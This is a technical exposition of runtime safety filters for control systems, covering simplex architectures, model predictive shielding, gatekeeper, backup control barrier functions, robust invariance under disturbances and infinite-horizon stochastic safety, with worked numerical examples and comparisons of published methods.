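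With a period of half a second, Bastani's check uses only the second row, so it rejects coasting and the car brakes. The gatekeeper software also uses the third row and lets the car coast.

Half a second later, however, the car has left R. It is still in the viability kernel V, but it is safe only if it coasts for another half second before braking. If the advanced controller brakes hard now instead, the car will stop on the crossing.

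The delayed switch is therefore safe only if the nominal controller behaves as predicted until the switch. Agrawal and Panagou ensure this by having the machine follow the committed trajectory. If the nominal controller suddenly commands braking, the software treats this as a new nominal trajectory. No candidate built from it is valid, so the car coasts for the remaining half second as planned. In Kim and colleagues' version, the software stores only the switching time and applies whatever the nominal policy outputs at each moment. If a new search finds no valid switching time, the backup takes over at once, which in this example means stopping on the crossing.

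This version is safe when the nominal policy is a fixed rule and the software predicts it exactly, because the rest of the old plan is then always among the new candidates. It is poorly suited to a human pilot or a neural network that reacts to unforeseeable events. If only such a controller's next action is available, the software can certify only a switch at the end of the current period, and gatekeeper reduces to Bastani's check.

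### Adjusting the action

A module that can only accept or reject proposed actions makes the ride jerky, because the car alternates between bursts of acceleration and full braking. Backup control barrier functions, which Chen and colleagues describe in a tutorial, instead change the proposed action as little as possible.

Let h_A be a function that is zero or positive exactly on A, and let h_B do the same for B. Write φ(x, τ) for the state that the backup policy would reach from x after τ seconds. The backup control barrier function is

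h(x) = min{ min over τ in [0, T] of h_A(φ(x, τ)), h_B(φ(x, T)) }.

The first term is the smallest clearance along the recovery, and the second tests whether the recovery ends in B. So h(x) ≥ 0 exactly when x is in R. If T is long enough for the car to stop, its smallest clearance is the margin d − v²/10.

At each moment the controller solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_adv‖² over all u in U, subject to dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0,

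where u_adv is the action that the advanced controller proposes. The function α is increasing and α(0) = 0, so h may fall quickly while it is large but may not fall at all once it reaches zero. The induction becomes a continuous argument that h never drops below zero. If the action enters the equations of motion linearly, as a force usually does, the constraint is linear in u and the problem is a *quadratic program*, a standard type that solvers handle quickly.

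For the car with α(h) = h, the constraint works out as u ≤ 5(h/v − 1). At 20 m/s this gives:

| Margin | Largest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|
| 28 m | 2 m/s² |
| 20 m | 0 |
| 10 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 0 m | −5 m/s² |

The car starts to slow gently well before it has to and brakes fully only when no margin is left. The backup policy is used to define R and may never run.

The function h is a minimum, so it has kinks where dh/dt does not exist, for example where the closest point of a recovery jumps from one obstacle to another. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by imposing the constraint separately at every moment τ of the predicted recovery. This creates a great many constraints, but inside R the program always has a solution, namely the backup's own action. If the system takes that action, the predicted recovery remains the same path, the clearances along it do not change, and each constraint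 reduces to α(h_A) ≥ 0. The constraint on the end of the recovery also holds, provided the designer has chosen α to suit the backup's behaviour inside B.

For any other action, the controller must compute how the whole recovery would shift. It does this with a *sensitivity matrix*, which records how much a change in each state variable now would change each state variable at a later moment. With n state variables, the controller must integrate n equations for the path and n² more for the matrix. The fixed-wing aircraft that van Wijk and colleagues simulated has eight state variables, so its controller must integrate 72 equations at every time step.

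Their own method needs only 24. It restricts the choice to mixtures of the two controllers,

u = (1 − μ)u_adv + μu_backup,

and uses the smallest μ between 0 and 1 that satisfies the constraints. Each constraint then involves a single unknown, so a short formula replaces the solver. When the car's margin is 10 m at 20 m/s and the advanced controller wants to coast, μ is 0.5. With more than one actuator, the best action may not lie on the line between the two controllers, and this method cannot find it.

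A computer can impose a constraint at only a finite number of moments during a recovery, so the drone can hit the 20 cm wall between two of them, just as it could between two decisions. At 20 m/s, with these moments 0.1 s apart, the drone travels 2 m from one to the next.

Rabiee and Hoagg (2023), in *Soft-Minimum and Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety with Actuation Constraints*, give a margin that closes this gap. Let the points be T_s seconds apart. Every moment on the path is then within T_s/2 of a point. If the state moves at a rate of at most l_φ, and the clearance changes by at most l_s per unit of movement, the clearance between points can be lower than at the nearest point by no more than

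½ T_s l_φ l_s.

Requiring this much clearance at every point is enough. For the drone, with clearance measured as distance to the nearest obstacle, the margin is ½ × 0.1 × 20 × 1 = 1 m. If the wall lies midway between two points, both are 0.9 m from it and fail the test. The same margin works for a simulated recovery in Bastani's method.

Closer points allow a smaller margin but add constraints. Rabiee and Hoagg avoid the extra constraints by merging all the clearances z₁, …, z_N into one smooth function,

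−(1/ρ) log(e^(−ρz₁) + … + e^(−ρz_N)),

which lies below the true minimum by at most (log N)/ρ. With 100 clearances in metres and ρ = 50, that is about 9 cm. The quadratic program then has a single safety constraint however many points there are. A second small optimisation measures how close this program is to having no solution, and the controller blends smoothly into the backup policy as that point approaches.

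The constraint on dh/dt applies only at the instant when the controller solves the program, but a digital controller holds its action for a whole period. Suppose the car's designer chooses α(h) = 4h to make the system less cautious. At 45 m and 20 m/s, the margin h is 5 m, so h may fall at up to 20 m/s, and the program lets the car coast. The ordinary one-period check rejects coasting there, so running it on the adjusted action would catch the error.

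*Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (Safari and Hoagg, 2026) combines adjustment with a stored plan. The controller always holds a plan that ends in B, and a quadratic program adjusts the current action and the plan together to improve performance. The program always has a solution because the controller can continue its current plan, let the remaining horizon shrink, and switch to the backup policy when the plan runs out. In 100 trials among dense obstacles, a ground robot never broke a safety rule and reached its goal more often than with nonlinear model predictive control or either of two barrier-based filters. This controller also checks the predicted path at a finite number of times, an approximation that becomes exact only as that number approaches infinity.

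### Computing time and trusted parts

Kim and colleagues timed three of these methods on two simulated tasks, a robot dodging an obstacle in a hallway and a car overtaking on a highway. The average computing times per step were:

| Method | Robot, one decision every 100 ms | Car, one decision every 50 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Model predictive shielding | 1.31 ms | 2.64 ms |
| gatekeeper, candidates in sequence | 10.86 ms | 3.63 ms |
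| gatekeeper, candidates in parallel | 1.30 ms | 2.97 ms |
| Backup control barrier function | 10.33 ms | 27.90 ms |

Averaged over five runs, every method finishes well within its period, but meeting every deadline depends on the slowest step, which an average doesn't show. The sequential version of gatekeeper tries the latest switching time first. On the highway this candidate was always valid, so the search ended after one try, but in the hallway the search often had to try many candidates. The barrier function method requires integrating 20 equations for the robot, which has four state variables, and 72 for the car, which has eight.

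Barrier-based Simplex should need less computation than any of these, because it only evaluates a few formulas and runs no simulation. At the other extreme, Mehmood and colleagues report that their F-16 model runs about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. In the two seconds between decisions, a processor could simulate 110 seconds of flight for one aircraft, but only about 7 seconds for each of fifteen aircraft simulated in turn. The aircraft need nearly two minutes to cross the circle, so a large group would require parallel processors or a simpler model. The ground robots have much simpler dynamics, and a check on seven of them that allowed for disturbances took about 2 milliseconds.

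Every method relies on the model and on the measured state. Beyond that, they differ in what the designer has to get right:

| Method | Must be correct | May be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Precomputed set | certificate, error bounds, backup policy throughout R | advanced controller |
| Simulated recovery | simulator, B, backup policy inside B | advanced controller, recovery policy outside B |
| Black-Box Simplex | plan checker, stored plan, first plan | advanced controller, backup generator |
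| gatekeeper | trajectory checker, stored trajectory, B, backup policy inside B | planner |
| Adjusted action | B, backup policy, sensitivities, solver | advanced controller |

A recovery policy that may be wrong still has to be repeatable. If Bastani's module simulates one version of a neural network and the machine runs another, or if the network makes random choices, a safe simulated recovery doesn't show that the real one will be safe. Black-Box Simplex avoids this by storing the commands themselves, but safety then depends on the plan checker, which is where the faulty test for the ground robots was. Van Wijk and colleagues point out that certification requirements may rule out using the solver in the last row on a large quadratic program in flight, which is one reason they wanted a formula.

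## Safe actions the check rejects, and progress it does not promise

With the gentle backup, which brakes at 2.5 m/s², the decision module does not let the car coast at 20 m/s once it is less than 90 m from the wall. Suppose the advanced controller is programmed to coast until the car is 60 m away and then brake at 5 m/s², which would stop the car with 20 m to spare. The module still rejects coasting, because its check doesn't take the advanced controller's later braking into account.

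A correct check never accepts an action that endangers the system, but it can reject many harmless ones, because it tests whether a backup manoeuvre would succeed if it began soon, even though the car may never perform it. Kim and colleagues call this problem "safety evaluation on backup".

### How often three filters intervene

Kim and colleagues measured the effect in simulation. They compared gatekeeper, which tries many switching times, with model predictive shielding, which tries only the next one, and with backup control barrier functions, which adjust the action. All three used the same advanced controller and backup policy in each task.

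In the first task, a robot had to drive down a corridor to a goal. An obstacle as wide as the corridor moved along it at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed, and restarted from the left each time it reached the far end. The robot could hide in a pocket in the side wall. Its backup policy was to drive to the pocket and wait there, or to stay near the goal if it had already arrived.

The second task took place on a straight five-lane highway. The advanced controller kept the car in its lane, which was clear, while another vehicle drove in the next lane. The backup policy was to move to an empty lane further over.

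| | gatekeeper | Model predictive shielding | Backup control barrier function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor: advanced controller's action left unchanged | 87.5% | 55.3% | 28.8% |
| Corridor: reached the goal | yes | no | no |
| Highway: advanced controller's action left unchanged | 100% | 67.5% | 60.8% |
| Highway: reached the goal | yes | yes | yes |

An example with invented numbers shows how a robot can get stuck in such a corridor. Suppose the goal is 12 m from the pocket, the robot drives at 1.5 m/s, and the obstacle will sweep the whole stretch in 10 s. The robot needs 8 s to reach the goal. But after 5 s it is 7.5 m from the pocket and needs the remaining 5 s to get back, so model predictive shielding turns it round, 3 s short of the goal. Gatekeeper also checks whether the robot can drive on for 3 s and then switch to the backup, which would only have to keep it at the goal. Finding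 this option requires searching at least 3 s ahead, and in the experiment gatekeeper searched 10 s ahead.

The percentages are averages over five trials per task, with random starting conditions for the robot or car, and Kim and colleagues do not report how much the results varied between trials. Dimitra Panagou, one of the four researchers, also helped to develop gatekeeper. Both tasks suit gatekeeper well, since the backup requires a detour while the advanced controller's own route is safe. On the highway, a backup that braked in its own lane would probably have narrowed the gap. The figures for the barrier function also count even the smallest change to an action as an intervention.

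The advanced controller was also a known rule that the software could simulate several seconds ahead. If the software could not have done this, gatekeeper would have had no advantage over model predictive shielding.

### The inclusion theorem

Kim and colleagues also prove a general result about a filter's *inactive set*, the states in which it leaves the advanced controller's action unchanged. If gatekeeper searches at least one control period ahead, its inactive set contains that of model predictive shielding, because the single switching time that shielding tests is among those that gatekeeper tests.

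The theorem compares the filters' decisions in the same state, with the same backup and model, but not over whole runs. Once gatekeeper accepts an action that shielding rejects, the two systems are in different states, and gatekeeper may then have to intervene more often. For example, it might let a robot into a dead end that shielding would have kept it out of.

The two inactive sets can also be identical. When the car is coasting towards a wall, waiting longer before braking never helps, so gatekeeper accepts nothing that shielding rejects. The theorem also does not guarantee reaching a goal. In the corridor, the robot never reached its goal, even though shielding accepted more than half of the advanced controller's actions.

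Gatekeeper's inactive set contains the interior of that of the backup control barrier function filter, but perhaps not its boundary. The proof assumes gatekeeper can switch at any moment, whereas the software tests only switching times that are whole numbers of control periods.

The barrier filter with α(h) = 4h lets the car coast at 20 m/s with 46 m left. Gatekeeper would also allow this if it could switch to full braking after 0.2 s, with 42 m left. If it can switch only every half second, it finds no valid switching time and rejects coasting.

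### Enlarging the recoverable set

The other remedy is to enlarge the recoverable set R, which can grow at most to the viability kernel V. R lies in A and is forward invariant under the backup policy, which is all a backup set needs. A designer can therefore use one recoverable set as the backup set for the next.

In the scalar example, B = [−1, 1] and a horizon of two periods give an R with half-width 1.92. Using that interval as the new backup set with the same horizon gives a half-width of 2.55, and a third round gives about 3. The module still predicts only two periods of recovery at each check.

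Uzun and Daş (2026), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion*, enlarge the backup set while the machine runs. Their filter simulates recoveries and stores balls of states along them. The backup policy carries each ball into the next, and the last ball in a chain lies inside B or inside an older ball. A later prediction can then end in any stored ball, because the rest of the way to B is already known to be safe.

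Reaching the next ball is not enough for invariance, because the state might leave both balls on the way. Uzun and Daş therefore require that the backup never carry the state outwards through the part of each ball's surface that the next ball does not cover. With this condition, the backup keeps the system in the union of B and all the balls. Adding a chain does not affect the older ones, so the proof still holds after each addition.

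In a simulated test of the method, a drone had to descend from a height of 11 m into a narrow slot, with a backup that climbed back to hover at 12 m. With a five-second prediction and no memory, the drone stopped at 8.64 m. A 7.5-second prediction got it down to 5.04 m, and a 10-second prediction got it to the goal. With memory, it reached the goal using a five-second prediction. The filter added balls three times, which lowered the limit of the drone's descent to 5.33 m, then 2.36 m, and finally to just below the goal.

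By the end it had stored 6,229 balls. Using them added at most 0.5 ms to each step, while doubling the prediction to ten seconds added 1.3 ms. (The search for new balls takes further computation, but the drone doesn't have to wait for it.)

*Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (Chun, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) computes a larger backup set around B before the machine starts. A sum-of-squares program searches for this set together with a new controller that steers the system from there into B. The combined backup uses the new controller outside B and the old one inside.

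The proof of invariance uses a time-varying set that contains the state. This set starts as the whole enlarged set and shrinks to fit inside B by the end of the horizon. The program requires it to stay inside the enlarged set throughout, so the state cannot leave the enlarged set before reaching B, where the old controller takes over.

In the two simulations, the advanced controller kept control for longer before the filter intervened, though only slightly longer for a quadcopter with four state variables. The method needs polynomial dynamics, and its search may not find the largest available set. The proof covers a backup that switches abruptly at the edge of B, but the barrier filter needs a smooth backup, so smoothing the switch requires a further argument.

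By the union argument, a module can accept an action if any one of its backups could recover from the resulting state. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* applies this to a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. The backup that drives at 1 m/s can recover from more states, while the one that drives at 1.5 m/s recovers faster.

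The module may also change backups during a recovery, but only if the predicted next state lies in the new backup's certified region, so the robot always has a recovery available. Each new backup must have a shorter worst-case recovery time than the one it replaces, so the module can change backups only finitely many times.

In a thousand simulated runs of each version, a fault reversed the advanced controller's steering. The slower backup alone took over at an average of 0.41 m from the path, the faster one alone at 0.39 m, and the pair at 0.44 m. The robot never strayed more than 1 m from the path. The pair let the robot get slightly further from the path before taking over, and recovered faster on average than the slower backup alone.

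Combining backups is harder for a filter that adjusts actions smoothly. In *SafeSpace*, Ong, van Wijk and colleagues (2026) give each safe set its own barrier function and relax every set's constraint except that of the set whose function is currently largest. When two functions tie for largest, both constraints apply in full, and a single action must satisfy both.

A drone may be on the edge of two safe sets, where one backup needs full thrust to the left and the other full thrust to the right. Either backup would keep it safe, but no single action satisfies both constraints. Ong and colleagues therefore require that the constraints can be satisfied together, which they call "conjunctive compatibility". In return, the controller never has to jump from one backup to another.

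*An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with a small verified region and extends it during operation to cover states the advanced controller tries to reach. When a proposal would take the system outside the region, the software computes everywhere the backup could take the system from a small box of states around the predicted result. If all these paths are safe and lead either into the known region or back into states already examined, the software adds the states on them to the region. The enlarged region is invariant under the backup because every backup path from the new states stays among them or enters the old region.

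If the proof fails, the software can try to repair the backup by searching for a *patch*, a short sequence of actions that leads safely back to the verified region. Every state on the patched route leads to the next one or into the old region, so the same induction works. The machine must install the patch before the module relies on it, because the enlarged region is invariant only under the repaired backup.

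Maderbacher and colleagues tested this with a simulated racing car whose backup steered to the middle of the track and stopped. The software needed many proofs in the first lap and about 40 per lap later. Each proof took less than a second. A module with a shorter deadline can let the backup take over and use the proof's result next time.

Larger boxes meant fewer proofs but more failures. Over 7.5 laps, the smallest boxes needed 2,945 extensions and the backup took over 123 times, while boxes four times as wide needed 803 extensions and led to 268 takeovers. Repair was much slower. Simulating ten laps with it took 4 hours on one track and 18 on another, so Maderbacher and colleagues recommend doing repairs before deployment.

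### Safety without progress

A decision module that rejects every proposal is safe if the system starts in R, because the backup keeps control. In one experiment, the racing car's backup before repair only stopped the car near the middle of the track, which met the safety specification. Guaranteeing that the machine will do something useful requires a separate argument.

One such promise is *transparency*, meaning that the safety mechanism leaves the advanced controller in charge when it can. The Black-Box Simplex design of Mehmood and colleagues achieves this if its backup generator finds a permanently safe plan that starts with the proposed command whenever one exists, and if the module accepts every such plan in time.

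The advanced controller then stays in charge as long as each of its commands could be the first step of a safe plan. Unlike safety, transparency therefore depends on the quality of the unverified generator.

Even a transparent module can't make a bad advanced controller useful. If that controller drives in circles, the module will let it. A good advanced controller may also fail to finish its task if the backup keeps undoing its progress. In the corridor, each retreat to the pocket was safe, but the robot then set off again under the same rules. If neither controller keeps a record of earlier attempts and the obstacle keeps returning in the same way, this cycle can repeat forever.

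The retreats can also be very short. Maderbacher and colleagues simulated two connected water tanks with an advanced controller that always kept the inflow high. It filled the tanks almost to their limit, then the backup closed the valve until the level had dropped enough for the next proposal to pass the check. The two controllers then alternated rapidly with the tanks nearly full. The water never rose above the limit, but such frequent switching might soon wear out a real valve.

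### Dwell time and stability

A designer can reduce such switching by making the backup keep control for a minimum time, called a *dwell time*. The main theoretical reason for a dwell time is stability, the tendency of a system to settle at a chosen state after a disturbance. Kloos and Majumdar's *Supervisor Synthesis for Controller Upgrades* gives an example in which two controllers are each stable, but switching between them makes the system unstable.

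The state moves around a slowly shrinking circle under the safe controller and a slowly shrinking ellipse under the new one. Switching at the wrong point of the turn puts the state on a larger ellipse, and in simulation this growth outweighed the shrinking. The safety rule restricted the controller's command at one point of each turn but did not limit the size of the swings, so the system satisfied the rule at every moment while its swings grew.

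Kloos and Majumdar restore stability by limiting how often the system switches on average. Each controller has an energy-like measure of the size of the swings, which falls by 2 percent per unit of time. With suitable scaling, a switch can at most double this measure. Switches must therefore be more than ln 2/0.02, or about 34.7, units of time apart on average for the decay to offset the increases. They round this up to 45 control periods.

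The rule cut the share of time the new controller was in charge from 75.4 percent to 6.3 percent. The safety rule forces the new controller to give up control after at most seven periods, and two switches must take an average of 90 periods, so no supervisor with this dwell time could raise the share above about 7.8 percent.

The safety induction does not require any of this, since the advanced controller may return as soon as a proposal passes the check. Waiting longer is also safe. But the advanced controller must never have a minimum dwell time, because the module could not reject a dangerous action during it.

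Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, propose a dwell time for a path-following robot and describe stability as a necessary condition for safety. Kloos and Majumdar's example shows that this is wrong in general. The claim is more reasonable for a robot that must stay close to its path, since ever-growing swings would eventually take it too far away. But even then, the ordinary check would keep the robot close enough without a dwell time, and the robot could still weave from side to side forever within the allowed distance.

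The later design with two backups returns control to the unverified controller once an energy-like function falls below a set level, rather than after a fixed wait. The paper presenting it argues that the system is then stable however often it switches. The function decreases under the backup, but nobody has shown that it also decreases under the unverified controller.

Dwell-time theorems have a similar gap. Kloos and Majumdar assume that the new controller is stable on its own, which designers cannot establish for most neural networks. A dwell time may still make a system with such a controller behave more smoothly, but it doesn't guarantee that the system will settle.

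## Which disturbances the guarantee can withstand

The decision module can reject the advanced controller's commands but not gusts of wind, so it must allow for gusts in advance. Its check and the definition of R therefore both include the words "for every disturbance in W", and the guarantee covers only those disturbances.

Enlarging W protects the system against more kinds of weather but shrinks R. Beyond a certain size of W, R is empty.

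### Acting before the disturbance is known

Suppose a pedestrian is about to step left or right just as a car swerves. For each step there is a swerve that misses him, but no single swerve misses him whichever way he steps. The situation would be safe if the driver could see the step before swerving.

A digital controller must choose its action before it knows the gust, because it holds that action for the whole period and the gust can arrive at any time during it. Robust invariance therefore requires a single action that works against every w in W. The controller can respond to the gust only at the next decision, when it measures the gust's effect on the state. A sensor that detects gusts before they arrive would help, because the predicted part of the gust would become part of the state and W would have to cover only the rest.

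*Verification and Runtime Assurance for Dynamical Systems with Uncertainty* (Abate, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the same order in its definition of a robust barrier function. At every state in the safe set, one action must satisfy the barrier condition for all w in W. Enforcing this directly would give a filter infinitely many constraints, one for each w. For a safe set with flat faces, the paper's method needs only one constraint per face, however many disturbance variables there are.

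### The largest disturbance the scalar system can take

In the scalar example, x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w with |u| ≤ 1, let the disturbance be anything up to w_max in either direction. An interval [−c, c] must meet two conditions to be robustly invariant. Whatever the controller does, the next state is uncertain by w_max either way, so c must be at least w_max. At the edge, full control must be enough to keep the state inside:

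1.2c − 1 + w_max ≤ c, that is, c ≤ 5(1 − w_max).

| w_max | Smallest half-width | Largest half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | none | none |

Once w_max exceeds 5/6, no interval satisfies both conditions, and no set of any other shape works either. By the same edge calculation, any invariant set inside A must lie within 5(1 − w_max) of zero. It must also be at least 2w_max wide to hold all the possible next states, and above 5/6 there isn't enough room.

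With w_max = 0.9, a constant disturbance of 0.9 drives the state from 0 out of A = [−10, 10] on the nineteenth step, even though the backup applies full force from the second step on. The induction proof is still correct, but it requires a control-invariant backup set, and none exists in A for this disturbance bound.

The only remedy is a stronger actuator. A disturbance can move the state to w_max, and by the next step the dynamics have multiplied that by 1.2. For safety to hold indefinitely, the actuator must be able to cancel all of it, because another disturbance of the same size may follow. The actuator's limit must therefore be at least 1.2w_max, which is 1.08 when w_max is 0.9.

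If the controller could measure each disturbance before acting, c would have no lower limit, because at x = 0 the controller could cancel w exactly. The upper limit would stay the same, because the controller already applies its maximum input at the edge. The threshold for w_max would rise from 5/6 to 1.

### Bounding every possible recovery

W contains infinitely many disturbances, so a decision module cannot simulate a recovery for each one. It can instead compute a set that is certain to contain every state the system might reach, and check the whole set.

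Abate, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions*, did this for a model spacecraft that turns on air bearings. A person with a joystick tried to point the spacecraft's laser pointer into a ring about 18 feet away. The safety rule required the beam to stay out of the ring despite disturbance torques of up to 0.02 Nm about each axis. The thrusters could deliver at least 0.5 Nm.

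The module uses boxes, which give a lower and an upper limit for each state variable. To find how fast a variable's upper limit can rise, it uses the upper limits of the variables that raise it, the lower limits of those that lower it, and the worst disturbance. It handles the lower limits the same way, with the directions reversed. A single simulation with ten variables instead of five bounds every possible trajectory.

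The module computed 6 boxes for 0.6 s of the joystick command and 150 more for 15 s of the backup. It accepted the command if the boxes along the recovery satisfied the safety rule and the last one lay inside B. Computing all 156 boxes took about 1 ms, and the controller made a decision every 100 ms. In a run of about a minute, the beam never entered the ring.

One run on a well-understood machine shows that the method is fast enough, but its logic has a gap. The check assumes that the command continues for 0.6 s before the backup starts, while the module may start the backup after only 0.1 s. An earlier takeover is usually easier, as with the car and the wall, but it can be unsafe, as with the car on the level crossing. Checking 0.1 s of the command instead would close the gap.

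A box contains every reachable state but also many unreachable ones, so the module may reject safe commands. Abate and colleagues got much smaller boxes by using angular momentum instead of angular velocity to describe the rotation.

The boxes stay small only if the backup policy adjusts its commands to the measured state. In the scalar example with w_max = 0.2, the error under a fixed list of commands keeps growing, which is why no such list was safe. If the policy instead measures the error e between the actual and planned states and adds −1.2e to the planned command, the old error disappears and only the newest disturbance remains.

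| Periods | Largest error, fixed commands | Largest error, with correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1.49 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 5.19 | 0.2 |
| 14 | 11.84 | 0.2 |

A *tube* is the band around the planned path that the system is sure to stay in. A planner can ignore the disturbance as long as it leaves room for the tube and for the corrections. Here the corrections can be as large as 1.2 × 0.2 = 0.24, so the plan may use only 0.76 of the actuator's force. This lets the planned state lie up to 5 × 0.76 = 3.8 from zero, and the actual state up to 4. That range is the whole viability kernel, so in this example leaving room for the tube doesn't shrink the set of states that can be kept safe.

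*A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) uses tubes of this kind in a version of gatekeeper. Its tube also covers unknown parameters such as drag, and narrows as the robot learns them. The tube runs only to the end of the mission. For safety without a time limit, its entire final cross-section must lie inside B, not just the planned end point.

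### Other drivers as disturbances

A driver can treat other people's actions as part of w. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) do this in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, which introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Suppose a car follows another in the same lane. Its distance is safe if it can avoid a collision even when the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. The required distance is

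vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b_f),

or zero if this is negative. The following car has speed v, takes a time ρ to respond, may accelerate at up to a until then, and afterwards brakes at b or harder. The car in front has speed v_f and brakes at no more than b_f.

The proof is again an induction. While the distance is safe, the following car can drive in any way. As soon as the distance stops being safe, the car must brake, and the definition of a safe distance guarantees that braking will prevent a collision. This required response is the backup policy, and the safe distances make up R. If every car on the road follows the rules, no car hits another. A car that follows the rules can still be in a crash if others break them, but it will not have caused the crash.

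The result depends heavily on b_f. Let both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s² and b = 5 m/s²:

| Hardest braking assumed for the car in front | Distance required |
|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 14.35 m |
| 8 m/s² | 29.35 m |
| 10 m/s² | 34.35 m |
| no limit (it may stop dead) | 54.35 m |

The last row gives the distance at which the same car, while accelerating, must brake for a wall. If the designer assumes the car in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s², but it hits a parked lorry and stops dead, the car behind can hit it at 15.8 m/s despite following every rule of the model. Assuming an instant stop instead requires a gap of 54 m, which other drivers will keep cutting into.

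The formula compares only where the two vehicles stop, which is enough if b is no greater than b_f. Suppose the following car can always brake at 8 m/s², but the lorry in front can brake at no more than 5 m/s². The formula then requires no gap, although the car would hit the lorry during the car's response time.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) object more broadly in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that allowing for the worst combination of conditions can leave a vehicle very little freedom, and that in some situations no behaviour is provably safe. The usual reply is that a model should cover what is reasonably foreseeable and that its assumptions should be visible to everyone. IEEE 2846-2022 follows this approach and lists the kinds of assumptions about other road users that a safety model should make. Others can then inspect the choice of W, but someone still has to choose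 the numerical values.

### Unbounded noise and compounding risk

Engineers often model wind or sensor noise with a normal distribution, which has no upper limit. No bounded set in the scalar example is then robustly invariant, because a large enough disturbance can push the next state outside from any starting state, whatever the controller does. The chance of leaving A in one step is at least p, the chance that |w| exceeds 10, so the probability of surviving n steps is at most (1 − p)ⁿ. This tends to zero as n grows, so the system is certain to fail eventually, though this could take longer than the age of the universe.

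In practice, how fast the risk builds up matters most. Suppose the controller makes ten decisions a second and the chance of failure at each step, given no earlier failure, is one in a million.

| Operating time | Steps | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 36,000 | 3.5% |
| 10 hours | 360,000 | 30% |
| 100 hours | 3,600,000 | 97% |

This calculation doesn't require the steps to be independent, because the one-in-a-million chance is already conditional on what happened in earlier steps. To keep the risk to one in a billion per hour, the earlier aviation figure, the chance per step would have to be about 3 in 10¹⁴.

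In *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, Li and Bastani (2019) extend Bastani's shield to random disturbances. Their shield simulates many random recoveries and fits a box around the simulated states at each step. They prove that, with high probability over the random simulations, the next state is very likely to be recoverable. They acknowledge that this does not make the system safe forever, since a large disturbance can arrive at any step.

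In their experiments, the shielded system was safe in every run, with 50 scenarios and three random seeds per task. The theory contributed little to this. With 1,500 samples and four state variables, their formula guarantees at 99 percent confidence only that each box contains about 84 percent of the possible states, which guarantees nothing over a recovery of more than a few steps. They also computed the boxes once and reused them, which the proof does not allow. The simulated disturbances never exceeded 0.01, so a worst-case guarantee might have been possible.

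### When safety forever has a positive probability

Random noise does not always make failure certain. Wind buffets a moving car, but it doesn't move a parked one. Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Characterization and computation of infinite-horizon specifications over Markov processes*, show that everything depends on whether such a refuge exists. (This is Alessandro Abate, not the Matthew Abate of the spacecraft experiment.)

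They call a set *absorbing* if, from every state in it, the next state is also in it with probability one. Their theorem has three conditions:

- The distribution of the next state depends only on the present state.
- This distribution varies continuously with the present state, in a weak sense.
- The admissible set A is compact.

Under these conditions, the probability of staying in A forever is zero from every starting state if and only if A contains no non-empty absorbing set. If A contains no such set, the probability of staying in A also falls at least exponentially with the number of steps. For some number of steps m and some ρ below 1, the probability of staying in A for m steps is at most ρ from every state, so the probability of staying for km steps is at most ρᵏ.

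The theorem applies most directly to a backup policy running alone, because abrupt switching between two controllers can violate the continuity condition. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues, 2014) studies the related problem of choosing actions to maximise the probability of such an event.

Tkachev and Abate's main example is x⁺ = μx + σxξ, where ξ is normally distributed and the safe set is A = [−1, 1]. The noise is unbounded, but it is proportional to x and vanishes at zero, so {0} is absorbing. Whether other states can stay in A forever depends on the average of log|μ + σξ|. If it is negative, the state tends to shrink, and states near 0 have a good chance of staying in A forever. Otherwise, every state except 0 eventually leaves A. If the noise term had constant variance instead of scaling with x, no compact set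 would contain an absorbing set, and the probability of staying in A forever would be zero from every state.

The result is extremely sensitive to the model. If a system with an absorbing set in A gains even a tiny chance at every step of jumping to a random state, possibly outside A, its highest probability of staying safe forever drops from 1 to 0. Tkachev and Abate point out that a negligible change of this kind can remove the absorbing sets from any model fitted only to measurements. A claim of safety forever therefore requires structural knowledge, such as a hard limit on the disturbance, as well as data.

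In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) assume that the dynamics are continuous, that A is compact, and that the disturbances are independent draws from one distribution. They also assume that the disturbances are limited to a known compact set W, and that every neighbourhood of every point in W has a positive probability. Under these assumptions, they show that the system has a positive probability of staying in A forever from at least one starting state if and only if A contains a non-empty compact set that is *robustly* invariant for W.

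The threshold of 5/6 therefore still applies when the disturbance is random. Suppose the scalar system's disturbance is drawn uniformly from [−0.9, 0.9]. The backup then keeps the system in A forever with probability zero, because a long enough run of unfavorable disturbances is certain to occur eventually. If the range is [−0.2, 0.2] instead, the backup keeps every state in [−4, 4] safe with probability one.

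Wu and colleagues use this to certify a system whose disturbance distribution is unknown. They first compute a robustly invariant set, which requires only W. They then use sampled disturbances to certify states from which the system reaches that set within K steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴷ. For a certificate with m unknown coefficients and confidence 1 − δ, they need (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m) samples. With ε = 0.001, m = 20 and δ = one in a million, that is about 68,000 samples. If K is 20, the system stays safe forever with probability at least 98 percent.

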